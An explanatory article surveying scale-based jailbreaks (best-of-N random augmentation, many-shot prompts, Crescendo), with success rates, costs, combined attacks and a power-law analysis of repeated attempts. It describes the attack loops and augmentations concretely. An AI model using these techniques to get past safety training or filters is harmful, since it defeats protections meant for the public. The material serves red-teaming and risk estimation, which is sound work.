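# Cheap jailbreaks that work by scale: best-of-N sampling, many-shot prompts and gradual escalation

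## What a jailbreak is, and how attacks came to be called simple or optimized

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce what its developer built safeguards to prevent. Users began sharing jailbreaks for ChatGPT almost as soon as OpenAI released it in late 2022, and researchers have collected and invented them ever since. *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, by Zhou, Sun and Meng, gathers 43 methods from 36 papers. Some methods need a copy of the model's weights and a lot of computation, while others need little except persistence. An attacker can send one request thousands of times with random changes to its spelling and capitalization (best-of-N sampling), fill a very long prompt with invented examples of a chatbot complying (many-shot jailbreaking), or start from a harmless question and escalate over several messages (Crescendo).

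Researchers have usually sorted jailbreaks into simple ones, which a person writes, and optimized ones, which a computer search produces. Attacks that work by sheer quantity don't fit well into either group.

### How a chatbot comes to refuse

A language model trained only to continue text is unlikely to refuse a request. Developers teach it to refuse harmful ones through safety training. In one common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and further training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer, including refusals of harmful requests. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) describe the result as a refusal mechanism, in which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines it.

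A model trained to refuse a question usually still has the knowledge to answer it in its weights. Suppose a company didn't want its chatbot to explain how to bake bread. Safety training would make the chatbot decline requests for recipes, but the model would still contain everything it had learned about yeast. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes jailbreaks as attempts to close the gap between what a model can do and what it is willing to do.

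Companies also surround the model with screening classifiers, separate models that read inputs or outputs and block those they judge harmful. Safety training and screening can fail independently, as Russinovich and colleagues saw when they tried Crescendo by hand on Google's Gemini Pro chat service. On two of ten tasks, the model wrote the forbidden text, but an output filter then blocked it. They confirmed this by running the same model through its programming interface (API) without the content filters. A success rate measured on a model without filters may therefore overstate how often an attack would succeed against the finished product. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, switched off Gemini's optional safety filter for their tests, reasoning that anyone intent on misuse would do the same. That reasoning is fair for services where the filter is optional,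 but the results tell us less about services where users can't turn it off.

Providers can also limit how many messages a user sends and suspend users who repeatedly trigger the filters. These measures don't make any single answer safer, but they make an attack that needs thousands of attempts harder to finish.

### Access, attempts and judges

The attacks someone can try depend on their access to the model. With black-box access, which is all the public has to ChatGPT or Claude, an attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, which anyone has when a developer publishes a model's weights, an attacker can also compute the model's gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prompt security, adds a gray-box level for attackers who see outputs and limited signals such as the probabilities a model assigns to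 its words.

The query budget is the number of attempts an attacker can make before stopping or being stopped. It matters because chatbots normally choose their words partly at random. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, write the attacker's problem like this:

find a prompt P such that JUDGE(P, R) = 1, where R is a response drawn at random from the target model's possible responses to P.

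Since R is random, a prompt that fails once may work the next time. And success is whatever the judge says it is.

The judge is the person or model that decides whether a response counts as a jailbreak, and judges disagree. Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges with three human experts on 100 prompts and responses, about half of them real jailbreaks. GPT-4 agreed with the human majority 88% of the time. Llama Guard, an open model for spotting unsafe text, agreed 76% of the time. It missed 47% of the jailbreaks but wrongly flagged only 7% of the other responses, compared with 16% for GPT-4. They chose Llama Guard because they preferred to be conservative, so their success rates are probably too low.

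False alarms become a bigger problem as attempts multiply. A judge that wrongly flags one response in a hundred has about a 63% chance of raising at least one false alarm over 100 independent attempts at the same request. Hughes and colleagues, who made up to 10,000 attempts per request, reviewed every flagged output by hand.

Studies also differ in what they tell a judge to count as a success. Mazeika and colleagues count a response if the model clearly tried to do the harmful thing, even if the code it wrote contains mistakes, because they want to measure a model's safeguards separately from its skill. Hughes and colleagues accept relevant information even when it is incomplete, though they report that most of their successes were comprehensive. Success rates of this kind measure how often the safeguards failed, and we can't infer from them how often an attacker would have obtained something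 useful.

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests for which an attack obtains an answer judged harmful. For M requests, let s be 1 where the judge reports a success and 0 where it doesn't. Then

ASR = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_M) / M.

If the attacker may try N times per request, the measure becomes ASR@N, the share of requests for which at least one of the N attempts succeeds. ASR@N never falls as N grows, so a success rate quoted without its N is hard to interpret. Mazeika and colleagues ran their target models in a deterministic mode, where the same input always produces the same output. This makes testing efficient but hides anything an attacker might gain by sending the same prompt again.

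Much of this work takes its requests from HarmBench, a test set that Mazeika and colleagues published in 2024. They built it because earlier papers had used at least nine different evaluation setups, and the permitted length of the response alone could shift ASR by up to 30%. The set contains 510 harmful behaviours: 200 are plain requests, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 come with a background passage that makes the request specific, and 110 include an image. The researchers drew on the usage policies of four AI companies and removed requests that many people would make for innocent reasons. They use a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, to judge responses in all but the copyright cases.

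HarmBench's first large comparison tested 18 attack methods on 33 models. Every attack had a low success rate against at least one model, and every model was weak against at least one attack. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones from the same family. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) still recommends HarmBench for developing attacks and defences side by side.

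Some of what best-of-N extracted may well have been available through a web search. Hughes and colleagues tested the attack on 159 of HarmBench's plain requests, the type modelled on older test sets like AdvBench. A member of the HarmBench team searched Google for answers to a sample of requests and found them for half of those from AdvBench, but for none of the HarmBench requests that come with background passages.

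### The two usual classes

The first jailbreaks to spread were prompts that people wrote by hand. Users posted them on Reddit and Discord from December 2022, and the best known family, "Do Anything Now", had ChatGPT play a character free of its usual rules. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,405 such prompts and attributes their quick spread to how simple they are to create. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) supports this with a study of 92 people, in which even inexperienced participants managed to construct working jailbreaks. Anyone can reuse a forum prompt by pasting it in front of their own question, but developers can also read the forums and filter for the prompts they find.

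*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, July 2023) introduced an automated way to write jailbreaks, called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG leaves the request as it is and adds a suffix that often looks like gibberish. The program searches for suffixes that make an agreeable opening to the reply more probable, on the theory that a model that has started to comply will continue. It uses gradients to find promising replacements for each piece of the suffix, tests a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. This requires white-box access, so Zou and colleagues ran the search on small open models and then tried the finished suffixes on closed ones. On the 2023 models they tested, trying several suffixes in turn produced harmful answers to 86.6% of 388 test requests on GPT-3.5 and 46.9% on GPT-4, but only 2.1% on Claude 2.

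PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) followed in October 2023. It does not use gradients, so black-box access to the target model is enough. An attacker language model writes a prompt, the target responds, and a judge scores the exchange. If the attempt failed, the attacker receives the prompt, the response and the score, and writes a new version. With at most 90 queries per request, Chao and colleagues reached an ASR of 48% on GPT-4 and 73% on Gemini Pro, but had no success against Claude 2. Successful attacks took about 24 queries on average, while GCG used around 256,000 queries per request in the same comparison.

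Most researchers distinguish handmade attacks from computed ones, but they draw the line in different places. Chao and colleagues separate readable, persuasive prompts from strings found by optimizing individual tokens (the fragments of text a model processes), which puts PAIR in the same group as the forum prompts. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts 17 attacks into six classes by how their prompts are produced, and it puts PAIR in the same class as GCG because both revise their text in response to feedback. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) and *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) first divide attacks by the attacker's access to the model, into white-box and black-box.

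The use of feedback most clearly separates optimized attacks from simple ones. On this definition, an attack is optimized if its text comes from a search that uses feedback from a model to improve each new version. GCG and PAIR both qualify, and a forum prompt doesn't. PAIR is a less clear example, though, because *LIAR* (2024), which repeated the PAIR setup with GPT-3.5 as the target, attributes most of PAIR's success to sampling many opening prompts and less of it to rewriting them.

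### Three attacks that fit neither class

Best-of-N sampling is a search in which a program repeatedly applies a random augmentation, a surface change that leaves the request intelligible, until a judge reports a success. Each attempt is independent of the ones before it, and the program needs no gradients or word probabilities. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Hughes and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 0.6% for a single unaltered request, 41% within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000.

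Many-shot jailbreaking uses one long prompt. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues filled it with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers questions it should refuse, then put the real request at the end. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a plain-language account of the same research, calls the technique "disarmingly simple". The prompt isn't optimized, because nobody revises it in response to the model's reply. It is hardly handwritten either, because Anil and colleagues had another model generate the examples, though they note that a person could write them. The attack had no effect on Claude 2.0 with five examples but worked consistently with 256.

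Crescendo is also hard to classify, because an attack that counts as simple when a person carries it out becomes optimized when software does. A person asks ordinary-looking questions, each building on the model's last reply, so that every turn (a user message and the model's reply) moves the conversation a little closer to the forbidden answer. When the model refuses a message, the person edits it and sends it again, which is called backtracking. Russinovich and colleagues say that their method involves no explicit optimization, but the person uses feedback to improve the next message, much as PAIR's attacker model does. The researchers also wrote Crescendomation, a program in which a language model asks the questions and a feedback loop refines them.

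| Attack | Access it needs | Role of feedback | Budget in published tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum prompt | Black-box | None once someone has written it | One message |
| GCG | White-box to build, black-box to send | Gradients guide each change | About 256,000 queries per request |
| PAIR | Black-box | A second model rewrites the prompt | Up to 90 queries per request |
| Best-of-N | Black-box | Tells the program when to stop | Up to 10,000 attempts per request |
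| Many-shot | Black-box, through an API | None | Up to 256 examples in one prompt |
| Crescendo | Black-box | Shapes the next message | Up to four attempts per task, by hand |

Neither label is a very good guide to how much time, money or querying an attack takes. PAIR is optimized, yet Chao and colleagues report that it jailbroke the open model Vicuna in 34 seconds on average, for less than three cents. Best-of-N is easier to explain but can need a hundred times as many queries. Many-shot jailbreaking takes no cleverness, but the plain version works only through an API, because consumer chat sites like ChatGPT don't let users insert a made-up conversation history. The expertise an attack requires can also change. Microsoft's public testing toolkit, PyRIT, includes Crescendomation, so people who could never have designed the search can still run it.

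Other ways of sorting attacks try to reflect the attacker's situation more closely. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Zhou and colleagues consider practical properties, such as whether an attack takes one message or many and whether its text reads naturally. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* starts from a malicious non-expert, and grades the harmful requests themselves as simple or complex by the technical expertise needed to write them. These are all reasonable guesses about what an attacker would care about, but they remain guesses until someone studies what attackers do and finds which properties of an attack predict that people will use it.

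## Best-of-N: repeating a request with random changes

Hughes and colleagues came across best-of-N sampling while testing models that accept speech. A single change to a recording, such as a higher pitch or a noisy background, raised the attack success rate by at most about five percentage points. When they combined several random changes and tried repeatedly, the attacks succeeded far more often, and the same approach worked on text and images. Before publishing in December 2024, they told other AI companies about the weakness through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They also released their code.

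A month earlier, Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) had tested a smaller version of the idea on 17 models in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*. They found that as few as 25 random alterations per prompt, compared with up to 10,000 in Hughes and colleagues' work, significantly improved an attacker's chances.

### How the loop works

A program runs the attack in four steps:

1. It makes random changes to the original request.
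2. It sends the altered request to the target model.
3. A judge decides whether the reply is harmful.
4. If the reply is harmful, the program stops. Otherwise it returns to the first step, until it has made N attempts.

For text, Hughes and colleagues used three kinds of change together. The program shuffles letters in the middle of longer words, switches letters between upper and lower case, and occasionally swaps a character for its neighbour in the computer's character table. A harmless request might change like this:

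> Please explain how to bake sourdough bread at home.
>
> PlSaeE exLPain hOx tO bKae SOudrOugh bRaed aT hMoe.

A person can still read the second line, and so can a language model. The next attempt starts again from the first line.

The search ends too early if the judge wrongly counts a reply as a success. To reduce these errors, Hughes and colleagues had the program ignore very short replies, replies that mostly repeated the request, and replies in which the model tried to decipher the scrambled text instead of answering it. The hand review then removed the remaining errors, but the program didn't resume its search on those requests, so some of the final success rates are probably a little low. The researchers attribute the apparent leveling off of success at high N on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 to this.

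### Results on the models of 2024

In the main experiment, Hughes and colleagues tried each of the 159 HarmBench requests up to 10,000 times. To get figures for fewer attempts, they reshuffled the recorded attempts many times and averaged the results, rather than running separate experiments. A figure for 100 attempts is therefore an estimate of what a typical run would achieve.

| Model | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 | ASR@10,000 | Cost at N = 100 | Cost at N = 10,000 |
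|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64% | 85% | 95% | $3 | $321 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% | $13 | $1,311 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% | $9 | $866 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% | $14 | $1,352 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% | $22 | $2,167 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% | $34 | $3,428 |

These models are now about two years old, so the numbers are best treated as historical. They were striking at the time because the same requests almost always failed when sent once and unaltered. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered none.

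On the Claude and GPT models, between 53% and 71% of the requests that eventually succeeded did so within 100 attempts. On the Gemini models, 22% to 30% did. The success rate kept rising with N along a smooth curve, which the researchers fitted with a power law, but each further gain cost more. On GPT-4o, going from 1,000 attempts to 10,000 raised the success rate by 14 percentage points and added about $780 to the cost.

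The often-quoted $9 price for 100 attempts on GPT-4o covers the fees for using GPT-4o as both target and judge, but not the time people spent checking the flagged answers. Hughes and colleagues call their figures total costs without stating whether the total is for one request or for all 159, so we can't read $9 as the price of one harmful answer. The costs also rise in exact proportion to N, as if the program kept running after it succeeded, whereas a real attacker would stop at that point and pay less.

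An attacker could also save money on the judge, which accounted for about 95% of the cost for cheaper target models such as GPT-4o-mini. Someone who wanted a single answer could use a cheaper judge or read the replies themselves.

The researchers also varied requests sent as images and audio. For images, the program wrote each request as text in a picture and changed the text's font, size, colour and position, as well as the coloured blocks behind it. With up to 7,200 attempts, this reached an ASR of 88% on Claude 3 Opus, 56% on GPT-4o, 33% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 25% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Images were consistently less effective than text, which reached 87% on GPT-4o with the same number of attempts.

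For audio, people read the requests aloud. The program then changed the recordings' speed, pitch and volume and mixed in noise, music or other speech. The ASR was 59% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, 71% on both Gemini 1.5 Flash and the GPT-4o model behind ChatGPT's voice mode, and 87% on DiVA, an open model built on Llama 3. Gemini 1.5 Pro's ASR was about ten points higher for audio than for text.

Two models with extra protection resisted better, but best-of-N still drew harmful answers from both. Circuit breakers are a form of training meant to disrupt a model's internal processing when it starts to produce something harmful. They lowered the ASR on a small Llama model from 94% to 52%. Cygnet, a more heavily defended system from the security company Gray Swan, had an ASR of only 5% at first. The rate rose to 67% after Hughes and colleagues adjusted its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer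 gives a model. About 90% of the flagged answers contained a notice that Cygnet's defence had activated, but by then the model had already written some of the harmful information.

### What the random changes do

The text of the request and the model's random choice of words in its reply both vary from one attempt to the next. Hughes and colleagues tried removing each source of variation.

First they sent the plain request 500 times without changing it, which did much worse than altering it. After 500 attempts, altered requests reached an ASR of 24% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 68% on GPT-4o, both about 3.5 times the rate for plain requests. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet they reached 56%, 22 times the plain rate. (The paper's text swaps the GPT-4o and Claude results, but its cost table supports the order given here.) With images, resending the plain request never worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

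Next the researchers kept the alterations but set the temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are, to 0. At that setting, a model always picks the word it rates most likely, apart from small irregularities in how the provider's computers do the arithmetic. Best-of-N still worked on every model. The drop in ASR for text ranged from 0.7% on Claude 3 Opus to 27.7% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers call the difference surprisingly small, which is fair for Opus but less so for Gemini, whose ASR was only 50% to begin with. ASR fell more for audio attacks than for text attacks. The researchers suspect that speech systems filter their input heavily and so remove some of the variation.

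Repeating the plain request 500 times at temperature 0, which removes both sources of variation, barely raised the success rate on any model except Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The alterations matter, but Hughes and colleagues found no pattern in which ones worked. They used models to compare lists of altered prompts that had worked with lists that had failed, and found no difference this way. In the audio tests, they applied 480 random combinations of changes to every request, and no combination worked on more than 4% of the requests. They also saw no sign that particular changes suited particular topics, such as slow speech for one and background music for another.

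Successful prompts were unreliable even for the requests they had originally worked on. The researchers resent each prompt 100 times at temperature 1, the setting used in the main experiment. On average, it worked again 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 24% on GPT-4o and 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The paper's introduction gives an overall average of about 20%, but its results section gives 30% for text. The model-by-model figures used here average 29%. At temperature 0, most prompts worked either nearly every time or hardly ever.

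Hughes and colleagues conclude that the attack succeeds because altering the input adds variance on top of the randomness in the model's replies, and that no particular alteration is responsible. This seems right, but it could describe two situations. Every altered version may have the same tiny chance of success, so the attacker only needs to try enough times. Or the versions may differ a lot, and the attacker is searching for one of the few that the model handles badly.

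When successful text prompts are sent again, their average success rates range from 15% to 46%. This suggests that the random changes help find versions that are more likely to work, rather than just giving the attacker more chances to get lucky. If all versions had the same chance, one that succeeded on the thousandth attempt should work again only about once in a thousand times. Easy requests raise the averages, but they probably can't explain the whole effect, because nearly half of the successes on Claude 3.5 Sonnet took more than 100 attempts. Audio successes seem to depend more on luck. Half of the successful recordings tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash worked again about 2% of the time or less.

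*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) later separated the two kinds of chance directly. It collected 300 replies to each of 100 altered versions of every request, using small open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Much of an altered version's chance of success was apparently settled before the model began its reply, because a simple statistical test could predict much of the difference in success between versions of the same request (R² = 0.69, where 1 would be perfect) using only the model's internal state after it had read the altered request.

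This would explain why resending a plain request stops helping. If the model handles that version well, an attacker will gain little from 500 more replies to it but might succeed by trying 500 new versions.

There are two reasons to be careful with this result. Most of Biroli's tests added noise to the numbers that represent the text inside the model, which requires white-box access, although a smaller check with altered characters found the same general structure. The automatic judge was also poor. In a blind human check, only 14% of the outputs it flagged on one model were harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter judge from HarmBench. Biroli repeated the analysis of two models with stricter labels, and the structure held but the absolute rates changed. Reviewing flagged outputs by hand, as Hughes and colleagues did for all of theirs, looks worthwhile.

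The number of attempts also depends on the request, and requests that are hard to get past one company's model tend to be hard elsewhere. Hughes and colleagues ranked the 159 requests by how many attempts each one took and found correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 between most models' rankings. For the model with circuit breakers, the correlations were only 0.3 to 0.5, which suggests that it resists in a different way.

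This limits what an attacker gains from each success. A universal jailbreak is one method that works across many harmful requests, reliably enough to support a long task. The best-of-N loop works on many requests, but a prompt it finds for one doesn't work for others, so an attacker with fifty questions has to run fifty searches.

It may also be hard to improve on random changes by using feedback. In the audio tests, speeding up a recording by 10% before applying a successful set of changes made that set about ten times less reliable. An optimizer makes small changes to a promising prompt and keeps the ones that help, so it would make little progress if small changes usually ruined successful prompts. Hughes and colleagues suspect for this reason that step-by-step refinement would struggle to beat their method, but they didn't compare the two, and the evidence comes from one audio model.

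### Combining best-of-N with other attacks

An attacker can make each random attempt more likely to succeed by adding a second jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues put a fixed passage in front of the request and then applied random changes to both. For most models, they used a variant of PAIR to find a single passage that would work with several requests.

That search failed on text for the Claude models, so the researchers used many-shot jailbreaking there, with 100 examples of an assistant complying. The examples were answers that best-of-N had already drawn from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o-mini on a separate set of harmful requests. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the examples alone succeeded on 6.3% of requests, and best-of-N alone reached 74% after 6,000 attempts. The combination reached 89% after 6,000 attempts. It had reached 74% after 274 attempts according to the paper's introduction,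 or 218 according to its detailed results. The figure of 218 matches the 28-fold improvement the researchers report.

| Model and input | Best-of-N alone, 6,000 attempts | Combined, 6,000 attempts | Attempts for the combination to match best-of-N alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, text | 74% | 89% | 218 |
| GPT-4o, text | 86% | 97% | 149 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, text | 45% | 57% | 353 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, text | 58% | 94% | 71 |
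| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, images | 32% | 70% | 353 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, audio | 59% | 87% | 31 |

The cost falls by less than the number of attempts, because providers charge by the length of the prompt and a prompt with 100 worked examples is many times longer than a one-line question. The table also leaves out the queries used to find the opening passage. But if a provider suspends accounts after too many suspicious messages, the number of attempts may matter more to an attacker than the bill.

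The 100 examples were nearly useless alone but helped a lot when combined with best-of-N sampling. A weak attack may still make a model slightly more likely to comply, which is sufficient given enough random attempts. We should therefore be wary of dismissing a method because it fails in a single-attempt test.

In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect against SAGE, a defence that asks the model to assess a request before answering it. On three small open models, 100 attempts with random character changes succeeded for at most 3% of requests. A single attempt that rewrote the whole request in another form succeeded for at most 4.7%, but 100 such attempts succeeded for 67% of requests on Llama 3.1 8B, 22% on Qwen2.5 7B and 15% on Gemma 2 9B.

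In this case the prompt stayed the same on every attempt, so the repeats relied on randomness in the model's output, including its safety assessment. Zhang and colleagues also checked how useful the answers were and found that only 24%, 8% and 1% of requests, respectively, produced an answer with specific, usable details.

### Results on newer models

Best-of-N still works on models trained to reason at length before answering. The final version of the paper, which Hughes and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, adds OpenAI's o1 to the list of models the method jailbroke. In an online discussion of the work, they reported an ASR of 69.2% on o1-mini after 3,000 attempts, compared with nearly 90% on GPT-4o-mini, though they had checked the o1-mini successes only quickly by hand. Reasoning seems to have made the model a little harder to jailbreak.

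GPT-4.1-mini, released in 2025, did no better. Promptfoo's *Best-of-N Risk Amplification*, a summary from a company that makes testing tools, gives an ASR of 92.62% for random text changes after 1,000 attempts. It also compares them with ADV-LLM, a program trained to write adversarial suffixes. ADV-LLM had the higher ASR after one attempt, but random changes overtook it by the fifteenth, so testing with only one attempt per request would have wrongly ranked ADV-LLM as the greater threat.

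The original character changes still work on small open models with no added defence. With 100 attempts at each of 100 HarmBench requests, Zhang and colleagues measured an ASR of 89% on Llama 3.1 8B, 92% on Qwen2.5 7B and 62% on Gemma 2 9B. They used GPT-5-mini as the judge and compared it with human labels on a separate set of 100 items, so these rates have been checked less than the 2024 ones.

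There seems to be much less public evidence on how well plain best-of-N works against the strongest models of 2026. System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, sometimes give success rates by number of attempts. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* quotes such rates for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, with 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. But these attacks came from a Gray Swan system that adapts to the model's behaviour, so they are closer to PAIR than to random spelling changes.

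The 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 has similar figures for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. VentureBeat reported that when the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, the success rate rose from 17.8% on the first attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, it reached 57.1% by the 200th. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. Repeated attempts still work against some newer systems, but these figures don't show whether random changes would be enough.

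Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tried six fixed methods, including ciphers and role-play, on newer Claude models without best-of-N's repetition. Across 7,826 harmful requests, these methods succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Claude Fable 5. Success required four of five judge models to agree. An adaptive search reached 8.5% and 5.0% on the same two models.

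Franco concludes that these models have almost completely neutralised fixed disguises. That may be true, but each method had only one try per request. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also looked very safe on the first try, with an attack success rate of 0.6%, but 10,000 altered attempts raised that rate to 78%. We would need a similar run on the newer models to know whether the problem is fixed or only the first-try success rate is lower.

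The best evidence of real improvement comes from FAR.AI, a research organisation that compared four leading models in July 2026. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the aim was to estimate what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each model reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which they defined as methods with an ASR above 75% in at least one of those areas. This standard is much stricter than one success in 10,000 attempts.

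According to *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), random search found many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Expert-guided search found roughly ten times as many as random search for the first two models, but also found none for the other two.

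## Why success rises with the number of attempts

Suppose that every attempt at a request has the same probability p of success, whatever happened on earlier attempts. The attacker gets nothing only if all N attempts fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 1%, a single attempt nearly always fails, but the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 63% over 100 attempts and 98% over 400. The model does not get weaker with repeated attempts. If its developer halves p to 0.5%, the attacker's chance over 100 attempts drops to 39%, but 200 attempts bring it back to 63%. Halving a small p roughly doubles the number of attempts needed, which may not stop a patient attacker.

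The formula only works if the attempts are independent. Best-of-N comes close because each attempt uses a new random version of the request, and p is then the average chance of success over all the versions the program might produce. Zhang and colleagues found that the attempts in part of their experiment were not independent. They had sent the same rewritten request a hundred times to a model running at temperature 0, which was in effect a single attempt. They raised the temperature to 1, ran everything again, and now recommend checking how many of the replies differ. The formula also doesn't fit PAIR or Crescendo, where each message depends on the previous reply, or a defence that always gives the same verdict on the same input.

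Repeating a request unchanged can be enough to jailbreak a weak model. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent the same 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023. None worked with a single try. After 100 tries each, at the default temperature of the software they used, about 42% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer, according to one researcher's informal count.

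### When some requests are harder than others

A test set contains both easy and hard requests, so putting the average p into the formula overestimates ASR. Suppose half the requests have p = 10% and the other half have p = 0.1%. The average is about 5%, and if every request had that chance, ASR@100 would be 99%. The true figure is about 55%, because 100 attempts succeed on nearly all of the easy requests but only about 10% of the hard ones. Another 900 attempts raise ASR to 82%, and almost all of that gain comes from the hard requests.

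For a given average p, differences between requests can only lower ASR@N. A developer who measures the success rate of single attempts and assumes that all requests are equally easy to jailbreak will therefore overestimate a persistent attacker's success rate across the whole set, and may underestimate the danger for the easy requests.

This also explains why Hughes and colleagues found that success across the whole test set followed something like a power law. For any one request, the chance that all attempts fail should shrink exponentially, by the same factor with every extra attempt, which is much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues reanalysed the best-of-N data in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) and found that the chance of failure did fall exponentially for each request. The average followed a power law because a few requests with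 a tiny p kept failing long after the rest had succeeded. They found the same pattern when small language models made repeated attempts at maths problems, so it isn't peculiar to jailbreaks.

### Deriving the power law

To turn this into a formula, we need to describe how p varies across requests. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its two parameters, α and β, give an average of α / (α + β). When α is below 1, many requests have a p close to zero.

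The derivation takes three steps. First, a request with success probability p survives N attempts with probability (1 − p)^N. Second, we average this over all requests, weighting each value of p by how common it is:

1 − ASR@N = ∫ (1 − p)^N · p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1) dp / B(α, β).

The integral runs from 0 to 1, and B(α, β) is the constant that makes the weights add up to one. Third, the two powers of (1 − p) combine, which leaves another integral of the same kind, with β + N in place of β:

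1 − ASR@N = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β) = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)].

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. As N grows, the second bracket approaches N^(−α), so

1 − ASR@N ≈ C · N^(−α), where C = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β).

Schaeffer and colleagues had derived the same exponent for the Beta distribution a year earlier. Feng and colleagues added a way to estimate it from a small number of attempts.

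For example, Feng and colleagues checked their method on simulated data with α = 0.4 and β = 4. These values give an average p of 9.1% and a C of about 1.69.

| Attempts per request (N) | ASR@N if every request has p = 9.1% | ASR@N if p varies with α = 0.4, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 74% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 89% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 96% |

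Once N is large, each tenfold increase in attempts leaves about 40% of the remaining requests without a successful jailbreak, since 10^(−0.4) ≈ 0.4. Halving the number of remaining requests takes almost six times as many attempts, so the best-of-N curves keep rising, but each further gain requires more attempts.

The power law is an approximation that holds only for large N. At N = 1 it gives an ASR of −69%, which is impossible. Feng and colleagues correct this by replacing N with N + β + (α − 1)/2, which gives 9.0%, close to the exact value of 9.1%.

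The requests that still fail after N attempts are roughly those with p below 1/N. In this example, 12% of requests have p below one in a thousand, and 11% still fail after a thousand attempts. How quickly success rises at large N therefore depends on how many requests have p near zero. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the power law has exponent b if and only if the density of requests near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1), regardless of the rest of the distribution.

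A smaller α means more very resistant requests and a slower rise. (Feng and colleagues state the opposite when they discuss how many attempts an attacker would need, but their own formulas support the version given here.)

### Forecasting from a small number of attempts

A power law would be useful to developers because it would let them estimate the risk from 10,000 attempts without paying for 10,000 attempts. Hughes and colleagues had already tried this with a curve they chose because it fitted their data:

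−log(ASR) = a · N^(−b).

This is nearly the same law. When ASR is close to 1, −log(ASR) is close to 1 − ASR, so a corresponds to C and b to α. The two forms differ when ASR is low. At 50%, for instance, −log(ASR) is 0.69 while 1 − ASR is 0.50. In the example above, fitting the earlier formula between 100 and 1,000 attempts would give an exponent of about 0.43 instead of 0.40.

Hughes and colleagues fitted their curve to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the final attack success rate (ASR), at 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The predictions were off by an average of 4.4 percentage points for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for audio. They were consistently too low for models whose final ASR was high.

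Feng and colleagues start from fewer attempts. They make n attempts at each request, count the successes and find the α and β that best explain the counts. They then project forward from the ASR they have measured:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^α.

The test used three attacks, two target models, two judges and the 159 HarmBench requests. With 100 attempts per request, the method predicted the attack success rate after 1,000 attempts (ASR@1000) with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. With 50 attempts, the error was 2.3 points. The paper's abstract and results both give the 1.66 figure, but its introduction gives 1.25.

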